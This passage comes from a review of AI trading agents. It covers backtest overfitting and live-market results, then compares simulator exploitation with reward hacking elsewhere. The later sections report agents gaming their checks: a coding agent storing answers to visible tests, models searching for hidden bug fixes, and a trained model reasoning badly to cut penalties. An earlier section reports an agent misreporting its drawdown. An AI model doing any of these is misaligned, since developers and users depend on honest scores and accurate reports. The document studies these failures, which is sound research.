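| EvoQuantLab, Chinese shares | May to August 2026 | 1.6 | 0.9 | none |
| EvoQuantLab, US shares | May to August 2026 | 1.6 | 0.9 | none |
| EvoQuantLab, cryptocurrency | April to June 2026 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 5 basis points |

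AQuA's agent receives only validation scores from the end of the 2010 to 2019 training period. The researchers left 2020 unused and reserved 2021 to 2025 for the final test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access could look at that data, so only the discipline of the people running the system keeps it separate. The Sharpe ratio of 2.5 includes steps that adjust the strategy to changes in volatility. A walk-forward test gave 2.0, which is the safer figure.

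Luck is an unlikely explanation for that result, because someone would have to test more than 100,000 independent worthless strategies to expect the best one to average a ratio of 2.0 over five years. Simulator error is a more serious possibility. The network predicts returns over the next 30 minutes, so the strategy probably trades often, and the simulator charges a small fixed trading cost and ignores market impact. Guo and colleagues do not report the cost at which the profit would disappear, and they keep the exact inputs secret.

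The cryptocurrency part of AQuA has no final test. The correlation of about 0.19 between its combined signal and later returns comes from the validation data that guided the search.

EvoQuantLab protects its test data more strictly, keeping it physically out of the agent's reach during the search. It also checks for overfitting by rerunning the whole search on scrambled data with the same number of trials. If the best result on real data is no better than the best results on scrambled data, the search has probably found only noise. This check works without estimating how many trials were independent, because the scrambled searches produce near-duplicates too.

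The final tests were too short to benefit from these precautions. Yang and colleagues report annualized returns of 18.34% for Chinese shares, 21.30% for US shares and 37.91% for cryptocurrency, but the actual returns were 5.3%, 6.2% and 7.2% over two to three and a half months. The share returns are before fees and slippage, according to an appendix. Trading half a portfolio's value every day at 10 basis points would cost about 12.6% a year.

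The same study took the formula with the best development result in each market and compared its Sharpe ratio in development and in the test. The ratio fell from 7.7 to 4.1 for cryptocurrency, from 2.5 to 1.0 for Chinese shares and from 5.2 to 2.5 for US shares. All three stayed positive, unlike those of any competing agent with more than one candidate per market. But the formula chosen for Chinese shares ranked at only the 36th percentile of its 36 candidates in the test, which is worse than a random choice would typically do.

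Developers can still see test data that is withheld from their agent. Yang and colleagues calculated test results for successive rounds of the search, for versions with parts removed and for three language models. They say that the agent received none of these results, but developers may still use such results to decide which version to publish. *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, instead lets each agent work on data from 2022 and 2023 within a fixed budget and then submit one frozen strategy for a sealed test.

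### Checking the backtests that agents build

All these systems give the agent prepared data and a finished backtesting program. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to provide both. A language model played an investor who had a strategy in mind and revealed its details only when asked. The agent had to work out the strategy, find data online, build a backtest that used no data from after a given date, and deliver the results. Programs then checked the dates, checked that each trade came after its signal, and recalculated the returns from the agent's list of trades.

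Cao and colleagues tested four coding agents and one model without tools on ten tasks, in 150 sessions. No session passed every check. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but all 35 failed at least one check run by a program. In 29 of them, the agent had not delivered the trades or prices needed to recalculate its returns. In 15, it had used data from after the cutoff or filled trades before their signals, and in 15 it had tested a different strategy from the investor's. A language model judge would have accepted 17 of the 35.

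In one of these sessions, the agent reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96% and said it had calculated this from its own account record. The record showed a drawdown of 21.91%, more than the 20% limit the investor had asked for.

No session passed, partly because the conditions were strict. Agents had 300 seconds per turn and ran out of time in 70% of their turns. Nearly every session failed two checks on whether the files were complete, and two sessions would have passed without those checks. Still, two financial experts reviewed 60 failed sessions and blamed the agent in 53.

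Cao and colleagues gave one agent, Claude Code, a memory that lasted between sessions and let it repeat each task with feedback. It eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. Every attempt faced the same checks, so this too was a search against a fixed test, and Cao and colleagues warn that the scores can reveal parts of the hidden strategy. Passing meant that the agent had delivered the requested strategy with a backtest that others could verify, not that the strategy would make money.

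## How trading agents perform in live markets

In a live market, the exchange decides which orders fill, the agent's own orders use up real bids and offers, and nobody knows the next price. Other traders can also change their behavior once they start losing money, unlike the fast traders in Byrd's simulation. The profit in a real-money account has no simulator error, because no simulator calculates it, but luck can still have a large effect on it over a few weeks.

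Trading with a small account is a weak test of price impact and competitors' reactions. An order from a $10,000 account barely moves the price of a heavily traded asset, and competitors are unlikely to notice it, let alone adapt within two weeks. Even a real profit may therefore not carry over to a large fund.

### Paper trading and real money

Paper trading gives an agent live prices and simulated money. The agent cannot see future data, and nobody can have tuned it to prices that don't exist yet. But a program still decides which orders fill and at what price, and simulated orders do not move the market. A market maker that profits from impossible fills in a backtest would keep doing so in a paper account with the same fill rule. *FinRL-X* (2026), which describes software for building trading systems, therefore treats backtesting, paper trading and live trading as three tests that can give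 different results.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compares the same trading methods in backtests, paper trading and real-money trading. Profit and risk differed materially between backtests and paper trading even over the same market period, so changes in the market can't fully explain the gap. Paper results were closer to real-money results, but still measurably different. With real money, none of the methods beat the market, and all had negative alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what market exposure explains.

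In other comparisons, too much else changes between the backtest and live trading. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) lists a system called QuantAgents with a Sharpe ratio of 3.11 in a backtest and 1.76 to 2.02 in live trading. The backtest covered US shares from 2021 to 2023, and the live test covered Chinese and Hong Kong shares for at most nine months from mid-2024. Over nine months the ratio has a standard error of about 1.2, so the live result is less than two standard errors above zero.

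*CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model portfolio managers, proposes treating a backtested Sharpe ratio more than about 0.2 above the live one as a warning of possible contamination. Its own live test lasted 18 trading days, and an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 3.7, so a gap of 0.2 would be indistinguishable from noise. *CLQT* sensibly compares the agents' decisions across its two tests instead of their returns.

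Conventional strategies have much longer records. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares rule-based investment products before and after their launch. Average volatility-adjusted returns fell from 4.1% a year in the 12 months before launch to 1.0% in the 12 months after. This drop of about three quarters is close to the 73% fall in Sharpe ratios that Suhonen and colleagues found for similar products. Sponsors also used backtests to help choose these products, though the products are not AI agents.

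### Two fleets of agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest public record of agents trading in live markets. It covers two systems that the researchers' own laboratory runs. In the first, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each managed by a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with little purpose beyond speculation. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% of accounts made a profit.

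Fees could explain much of the loss. Every trade cost 2.3%, so 15 round trips with the whole account would halve its value even if prices never moved. On 1 March, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour. A paper-trading program could have filled all their orders at one price, but in a real market each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

The second fleet ran from June to August 2026, with about 100 agents active at a time. They traded about 100 perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire, on the Hyperliquid exchange. Most agents had $10,000 of simulated money. The fleet lost $217,000 up to 26 July, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulator charged no slippage and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have. Its rules mostly favored the agents, so they would probably have lost more in real trading.

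Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' round trips made money, compared with 50% of the humans'. Positions opened on the same day share the market's movements, and Barton and colleagues found that treating them as independent makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The human sample also came from a leaderboard, which may favor successful traders.

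Broader evidence supports the finding that the agents had no directional edge, meaning no ability to predict whether prices will rise or fall. Barton and colleagues grouped the agents by strategy, prompt and starting date, and no group's profit was reliably above zero. An agent's rank in one period was almost unrelated to its rank in the next.

The software around the model had a clearer effect on behavior:

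- Users set a risk slider with five levels. Each level added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. Median leverage was five in calm and volatile markets alike, although volatility differed almost sixfold.
- The prompt listed the three assets that had risen most. Agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list.
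- One prompt told agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position by force. They did so for 45% of new positions and chose the same sizes anyway.

Forced closures affected only 3% of positions but caused 74% of gross losses. Barton and colleagues calculated that closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points. The calculation is a backtest on recorded positions, so the rule still needs a live trial. Even the best of the 16 exit rules they examined lost about 10 basis points per position.

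### Results of the public contests

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, is the best-known contest with real money. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reported that Qwen gained 22.3% and that DeepSeek was the only other model to make money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), DeepSeek gained 4.9% and the other four models lost 31% to 63%.

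The ranking depended heavily on when the contest ended. About a week earlier, both leaders had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading with similar assets and leverage. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the leader had at that point. If each of the six contestants independently had that chance, at least one would do as well 47% of the time.

In the next season, in late 2025, eight models each started with $10,000 in each of four competitions, trading tokens that follow US technology shares. The rules differed between competitions; for example, one let the models see their rivals' results and another encouraged high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 accounts made money and that the accounts' combined value fell by about a third. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the competition that showed rivals' results.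 Sina reported that it gained 12% across all four competitions. Each model entered each competition only once, so no result was repeated under the same conditions. A second full season had not started by late November 2026.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. All six lost money over 57 days. Unlike shares, these contracts have no general upward trend, so buying them at fair prices should earn about zero before costs. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, a rival exchange, but they started there four weeks later and could choose from many more markets.

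The newest test, *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran 200 accounts on live US prices in October 2026, each with $100,000 in simulated money. Each of four model families had 50 accounts. Some agents worked alone, and others could read their peers' messages or notes.

| Test | Length | Money | Accounts | Profitable accounts | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
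| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | real | 6 | 2 | −28% |
| Alpha Arena, next season | about 2 weeks | real | 32 | 6 | about −33% |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | real | 6 | 0 | −23% |
| Fayaz and colleagues | 7 trading days | paper | 200 | 136 | +0.6% |

The 200 accounts provide far fewer than 200 independent results. All 50 agents based on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate. If the returns of N accounts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

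N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent accounts. For 50 accounts with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. More copies of one model help to measure how much its decisions vary, but they add little evidence about whether its favorite shares were a good choice.

No one can repeat a live contest, so a developer cannot test next year's model on the days that produced this year's ranking. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design trading strategies, notes that live results come from a single time window and that models can trade very differently from run to run.

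### Market exposure and skill

In Fayaz and colleagues' study, 136 of the 200 accounts made money, but only 35 beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which rose 1.9%. The accounts earned about $124,000 in total. Their holdings of that fund earned $125,000, so everything else they bought lost about $1,000 overall. Gains on energy shares almost exactly offset losses on semiconductors and other holdings.

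A regression can separate market exposure from skill for any account with daily returns. In its simplest form,

account return − safe return = α + β × (market return − safe return) + noise

Beta (β) measures how strongly an agent's account moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure does not explain. Suppose shares fall 20% in a year, cash earns 2%, and an agent keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash. With a beta of 0.5 and no alpha, it earns 2 + 0.5 × (−22) = −9%. It beats the market by 11 percentage points because it held half its money in cash, without any skill in choosing shares.

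Wang applied a version of this regression that also accounts for company size, growth shares and recent winners. The agents in this study never traded live; they traded in a replay of past markets designed to exclude look-ahead leakage. The replay let Wang run three of the six models several times over the same periods with different random seeds, which is impossible in a live contest.

After every fifth market close, an agent saw the prices of 56 large US companies and only headlines published before the close. Its orders filled at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. To check for leaks, Wang replaced all later prices and headlines with random ones and tested whether anything the agent had already seen changed. A simple rule for trading on company news earned 32 basis points per trade when the program matched news to prices by date, but lost 7 basis points per trade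 when the program used the publication time and the next opening price.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did little better than random shares from the same sectors, ranking at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would be chance.

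In 2022, all six models lost less than the market, but on average they had only 44% of their money in shares. A single line in the prompt asking for at least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut one model's allocation to shares by 30 percentage points without improving its stock selection. In both this study and the fleet record, people's settings and instructions strongly affected how much risk the agents took but did not make them better at predicting prices.

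### Unpublished results

Published trading systems report much better results than agents in live contests. Nguyen and Pham found reported returns from 23% to more than 400%. They applied five standards for a reliable test, and none of the eight systems with trading results met more than two. Researchers can leave failed systems out of their papers, but a contest that names its entrants in advance has to show the losers too. Even then, the winner gets most of the attention. According to a count by the blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made money in each of 11 contests, but the median model made money in only two.

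Public results can also leave out successful agents. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on the blog magis, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, agrees that public trading bots have shown no lasting advantage. But many techniques that professional funds use are unpublished, so a language model may never have learned them, and a trader with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret. In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor reprinted, Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster execution.

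The public results may not apply to private firms, because Wang's agents had only public prices and headlines, and nobody has shown that an agent with a valuable private signal would also fail. But secrecy is not evidence of success, since firms whose agents lost money also have little reason to publish. A private agent may also profit mainly from the signal its developers supply, in which case its returns would show little about the model's own ability to trade.

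## How exploiting a market simulator compares with other reward hacking

Like trading agents, other AI systems can score well without doing what their developers wanted. A simulated robot can earn a high score for walking by sliding along the ground, and a coding agent can pass its tests with a program that doesn't work. AI researchers call this reward hacking (or specification gaming). Some apply the term to trading agents too, but they don't all mean the same failure by it.

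### What counts as reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" to mean a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and it counts the training environment as part of the specification. The sliding robot comes from its collection of examples. The robot's reward may have been sensible, but the simulated physics had a mistake. On this view, an agent that profits from missing market impact, easy fills or look-ahead leakage is reward hacking, because the program miscalculates profit, even though profit is what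 the developer wants.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. They compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent actually receives. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected return. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second policy earns twice the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, every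 proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

This version compares two rewards in the same environment. It suits a simulator that omits a fee, because the fee can be treated as a deduction from the reward. A simulator that omits market impact or fills orders too easily also gets later prices or the agent's holdings wrong, which is why *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, discussed earlier, compares a simulator with reality instead of one reward with another.

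Lucky selection fits the formal definition least well, because J is an average over all possible histories, while a backtest uses only one.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize.

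In the regressional form, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Choosing the strategy with the best of many backtests is an example, because the winner tends to have been lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat and recommends Bayesian statistics, as Smith and Winkler did for the optimizer's curse.

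In the extremal form, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the earlier example, a flat fee of 10 basis points is about right for an order of 0.25% of a stock's daily volume but far too low for an order of 4%. An agent that finds large orders most profitable will move to the range where the fee is too low. A simulator that fills orders too easily can have the same effect if the agent learns to place its bids where a real order would rarely fill.

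The causal form occurs when a third factor raises both the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the scoring model may learn to favor length, and a language model trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better. Look-ahead leakage is similar because, among strategies without leakage, a better forecast raises both the backtest result and later profit, while using a leaked price raises only the backtest result.

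In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure. The fast traders in Byrd's simulation used the balance of orders to measure demand. The learning agent placed orders that distorted that balance, so it was gaming other traders' measure instead of its own reward.

The forms overlap, because a developer who picks the best of a dozen ordinary strategies in a slightly inaccurate simulator is likely to pick one that benefited from the simulator's errors as well as from luck.

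The size of the largest errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Further optimization then does harm.

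The error that luck adds to a measured Sharpe ratio is roughly normally distributed. Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayesian adjustment, the true ratio is on average a fifth of the measured one, so the strategy with the higher measured ratio is still the better choice. Simulator errors can be much larger. In the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, one leak raised a ratio of 0.68 to more than 22. A single error of that size is enough to put a worthless strategy at the top of a list of thousands, though a few such errors do not prove that simulator errors follow a power law.

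### Whether overfitting deserves the name

Supporters of the broad usage can point out that *On Goodhart's law* describes overfitting as an instance of the law. They can also argue that overfitting meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because a developer who trains an agent on a replay of one year has, in effect, specified "make money in this year". The order-execution agent that memorized when the price peaked, and sold nearly everything then, satisfied that specification but was useless for any other period.

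Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by cause, which gives a reason to distinguish reward hacking from overfitting. They put reward hacking among the failures of a wrong objective, which would do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They put bad decisions that result from too little data in a separate class. With unlimited market history, an agent could not overfit, but it would still exploit a fee missing from the simulator.

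The narrower usage is more helpful to a trading developer because simulator exploitation and backtest overfitting need different fixes. Training on more data gives an agent more practice at exploiting the simulator's flaws, while correcting the fee formula doesn't remove a strategy that profited by luck. The distinction is least clear when the simulator replays a single price history, because an agent can learn chance price movements just as it would learn a bug.

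### Trade-R1, where the reward was a noisy return

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad meaning of reward hacking. It argues that market returns are so noisy that a language model trained on them learns to reward hack by memorizing past winners and inventing reasons to buy them.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to read a day's financial news, write out its reasoning and choose Chinese shares. The basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 index and trading costs of 0.15% each way. Training used news from July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered July to October 2025 and included US shares, which the model had never trained on.

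A second language model judged the reasoning. It gave scores from 0 to 1 for how well the news supported the reasoning, how well the reasoning supported the choice of shares, and how well the news supported that choice. The average of the three is the consistency score, s. The proposed remedy uses it to adjust the return, r:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% if the reasoning is fully consistent and as 2% if it is not consistent at all. A 4% loss counts as 4% in the first case and 8% in the second. Sun and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus of 2s to the return. The margins in the table are standard deviations between runs.

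| Model | Chinese return | Chinese consistency | US return | US consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 0.897 | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 0.774 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 0.437 | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 0.659 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 0.956 | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 0.758 |
| Proposed remedy | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 0.974 | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 0.777 |
| Market index | 17.91% | – | 10.43% | – |

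The Chinese returns do not look like overfitting. Training on returns alone raised the return by five percentage points in four months that the model had not trained on. Consistency fell from 0.897 to 0.437, which shows that the written reasons no longer matched the choices, but the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasons. This is a problem only if the developer also wanted reasoning that a person could check. In that case, the reward left out part of the goal, which Amodei and colleagues would call a negative side effect. Sun and colleagues would need to compare the model's returns in training and in the test to show that it had fitted noise, and the table covers only the test.

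The US result is closer to reward hacking under a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy optimized for it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. If the untrained model is the reference and the test return is the true reward, training on returns alone meets this condition in the US, where it lowered the return by 4.3 points, but not in China. However, a model that had learned something real about Chinese shares could also do worse in a market it wasn't trained on.

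The model trained with the remedy returned 15.34% in the US market, still below the untrained model's 16.90%. If each figure is the average of five runs, that gap is only 0.6 standard errors, and the remedy's lead over training on returns alone is 1.4 standard errors. These standard errors cover only the variation between runs, and since all the runs shared the same four months, luck with the period adds further uncertainty. Both markets were rising, and no version of Qwen, trained or untrained, matched the Sharpe ratio of its market index.

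The consistency score is also weak evidence that the remedy works, because the remedy trains the model to raise that score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge. A simpler version of the reward shows how easily a model can exploit the score. It multiplied the return by s, so a low score made a loss smaller. The model's average consistency was 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reduce its penalties by reasoning badly. This is also reward hacking in the narrow sense, since more data would not have changed what the formula rewarded.

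### Errors in physics and games

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, many directly from the researchers involved. It divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is flawed, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. An exploited market simulator usually belongs to the second group.

One of their cases is a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding. At first the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running with it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the space, both teams developed the kind of tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as building forts and using ramps to climb over them. Then the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it over the hiders'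 walls, because the program let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the outer wall.

The playground's designers left out limits that a person would take for granted, just as the designer of a market simulator may leave out the limit on how many shares are for sale at one price. Fixing one error did not end the problem, because continued training exposed another.

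Agents can also exploit simulators learned from data. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside the imitation. The agent discovered movements that stopped the imitated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Such a policy fails in the real game because it relies on leading the network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. They also noted that the agent could see the network's internal state, while a player of the real game cannot see the game's.

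Zhang and Yu's simulated market carries the same risk, since a neural network computes the next price from the traders' combined actions. The network learned from recorded prices, so a sequence of orders that no one had ever placed would fall outside its training data. Their test on recorded prices, which could not respond to the agent, is only weak evidence against such an exploit.

### Coding agents that pass the visible tests

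*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Measuring this gap is much like comparing a backtest with results from a later period.

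The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex wrote one that recognized each visible test and returned a stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the one with stored answers. A developer who tests many trading strategies and keeps the one with the best backtest makes the same kind of choice.

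More searching did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the worst cases grew. The gap also tended to be larger for longer programs. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Deliberate exploits like the compiler were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues count such failures in their gap but say they were not deliberate. An incompetent programmer could produce the same result, so the gap measures how far the visible score overstates quality, but not why. When they also made tests of combined features visible, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for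 the compiler task rose by 25 points.

### Coding agents that look for the later answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied a closer counterpart of look-ahead leakage. Developers often train and test coding agents on old bugs from public software by restoring the project to its state before the repair and asking the agent to fix the bug. If the project's stored history still includes later versions, the agent can find the actual repair there, much as a trading agent can find tomorrow's price in a row of data that mistakenly includes it.

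Gui gave nine models 20 such tasks from three large projects, running each task three times. The environment had no internet access, and Gui had removed the projects' later versions. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, searching the project's history, then its underlying storage, and sometimes the rest of the computer. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search came on a task where Gui considered it ordinary engineering. More models tended to search for the answer on harder tasks.

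Gui believes the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments that did leak the answer. Gui observed only finished models, so the study did not test this explanation. Programmers routinely check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and an agent might do so without having learned to cheat. Gui allowed for this by counting routine browsing of the history as honest.

Exploiting a leak in a trading backtest usually requires no search, because the future price is already in the agent's inputs. But unlike a regression model, a research agent with access to files can search for more, so removing future data from its inputs is not enough if the same data are stored elsewhere on the computer.

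The two fields also treat memory differently. Gui counts a repair remembered from training data as honest, but researchers who test trading agents treat remembered prices as leakage. The difference is justified because a remembered repair still fixes the bug and may help with similar bugs in future, whereas a trading agent can't remember future prices. But memory inflates scores in both fields when they are used to measure how well a model solves new problems.

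### Where trading is easier and where it is harder

Exploitation is harder to detect in trading than in coding because trading results are much noisier than test results. A program that fails a test will normally fail it again. SpecBench has an average of 93 held-out tests per task. Even if those were a random sample of all possible tests, the standard error of the pass rate would be at most about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 97 points. A trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 still earns less than safe government debt in about one year out of six, and a worthless strategy earns more than that debt in half of all years. A developer may therefore need years of results to find out that a strategy has no merit. But someone who suspects a particular simulator error can rerun the same trades with that error corrected, and the market noise cancels out because it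 is the same in both runs.

Trading exploits are also harder to see. Anyone watching the hide-and-seek game will notice a seeker riding a box, and a programmer reading the false compiler will find the stored answers. But a list of 10,000 small profits looks the same whether they came from good forecasts or from fills that no exchange would have given. Some trading exploits do stand out, such as one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 22, and exploits in other fields can also fool observers. In one of Dharna and colleagues' cases, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the people judging it thought it had grasped the object.

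*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made exploits easy to detect by planting loopholes in text games. In single-player games, a hidden file might contain the solution, or the game's code might contain a bug. A program recorded every time a model used a loophole. Across 12 models and four kinds of loophole, the models used one in an average of 17% of runs. Explicitly forbidding exploits made them less frequent but did not stop them. The method reliably counts the use of planted loopholes, but a market simulator can also contain errors that nobody knows about, and the method would not detect when an agent exploits those.

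Real use exposes a misleading score most easily in trading, because a live account is charged real fees from the first trade and its balance measures what the developer wanted. Building a simulated robot provides a similar test. A coding agent's program, however, may seem to work for months before it fails when a user combines two features. If a trading agent's profit depended on a simulator error, live results will eventually show it, though noise delays this and the developer loses real money in the meantime.

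Testing in the real world does not expose a strategy whose profit is real but unacceptable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is rewarded for making money on the stock market and turns to illegal manipulation. As with the spoofing that Byrd's agent learned, the profit could be genuine. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in a fusion reactor. A learned controller kept the plasma stable on the real machine by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, but it put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to use it again. In both cases the reward does not account for the harm, so a real test confirms the high score.

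An agent's design determines whether it can act on the scoring program itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits mistakes in the reward, from reward tampering, which changes or bypasses the process that calculates it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction somewhat imprecise. A trading policy that outputs only the number of shares to buy or sell cannot rewrite its profit calculation. In this respect it is safer than either a coding agent that works on the same computer as its tests or a language model that writes its own backtest.

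Restricting an agent's actions does not always stop it from exploiting the software around its task. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that could only give orders to their soldiers. The agents learned to march the soldiers out of the area that the training program controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over and won battles for them.

A live trading agent can move the price that determines its own reward, even though it cannot edit the exchange's records. Suppose it holds 10,000 shares of a rarely traded company at $10 and buys another 100 at $10.50. If its reward is the change in its account balance, and shares are valued at the last trade price, the agent is rewarded for a $5,000 profit, even though it probably could not sell the whole holding at $10.50.

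## What out-of-sample testing offers the training of AI agents

In finance, a developer tests a strategy on data that wasn't used to develop it. The equivalent for an AI agent is a held-out environment, a simulated task with its own scoring program that the developer keeps out of training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments used to train language-model agents at about a million, so developers can hold some back with little loss to training.

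### The argument for held-out environments

Training rewards any behavior that scores well in the training environments, including behavior that works only because of errors in those environments. That behavior should stop scoring well in environments that were not used for training or selection. The resulting drop in the agent's score measures how much of its training score came from exploitation or luck.

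This works only if the held-out environments lack the errors of the training environments. On average,

training score = ability + shared errors + training-only errors + luck

held-out score = ability + shared errors

Ability is the score the agent would get if the scoring were correct. Subtracting one line from the other removes the shared errors, however large they are. Suppose three agents have these pass rates:

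| Agent | Training environments | Held-out environments | Gap | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for a lucky seed | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 55% |
| Exploits an error in both sets | 85% | 85% | 0 | 55% |
| Behaves differently in tests | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40% |

Out-of-sample testing identifies an agent that scored well by luck. If a developer trains an agent with ten random seeds and keeps the best, part of its score comes from luck in the episodes used for scoring. Testing on new episodes removes that part, but a seed that produced a better policy keeps its lead. The choice of seed can matter a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward designs on three seeds, using held-out questions. A reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words collapsed for about 60 training steps on one seed but had the highest score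 of the run on another.

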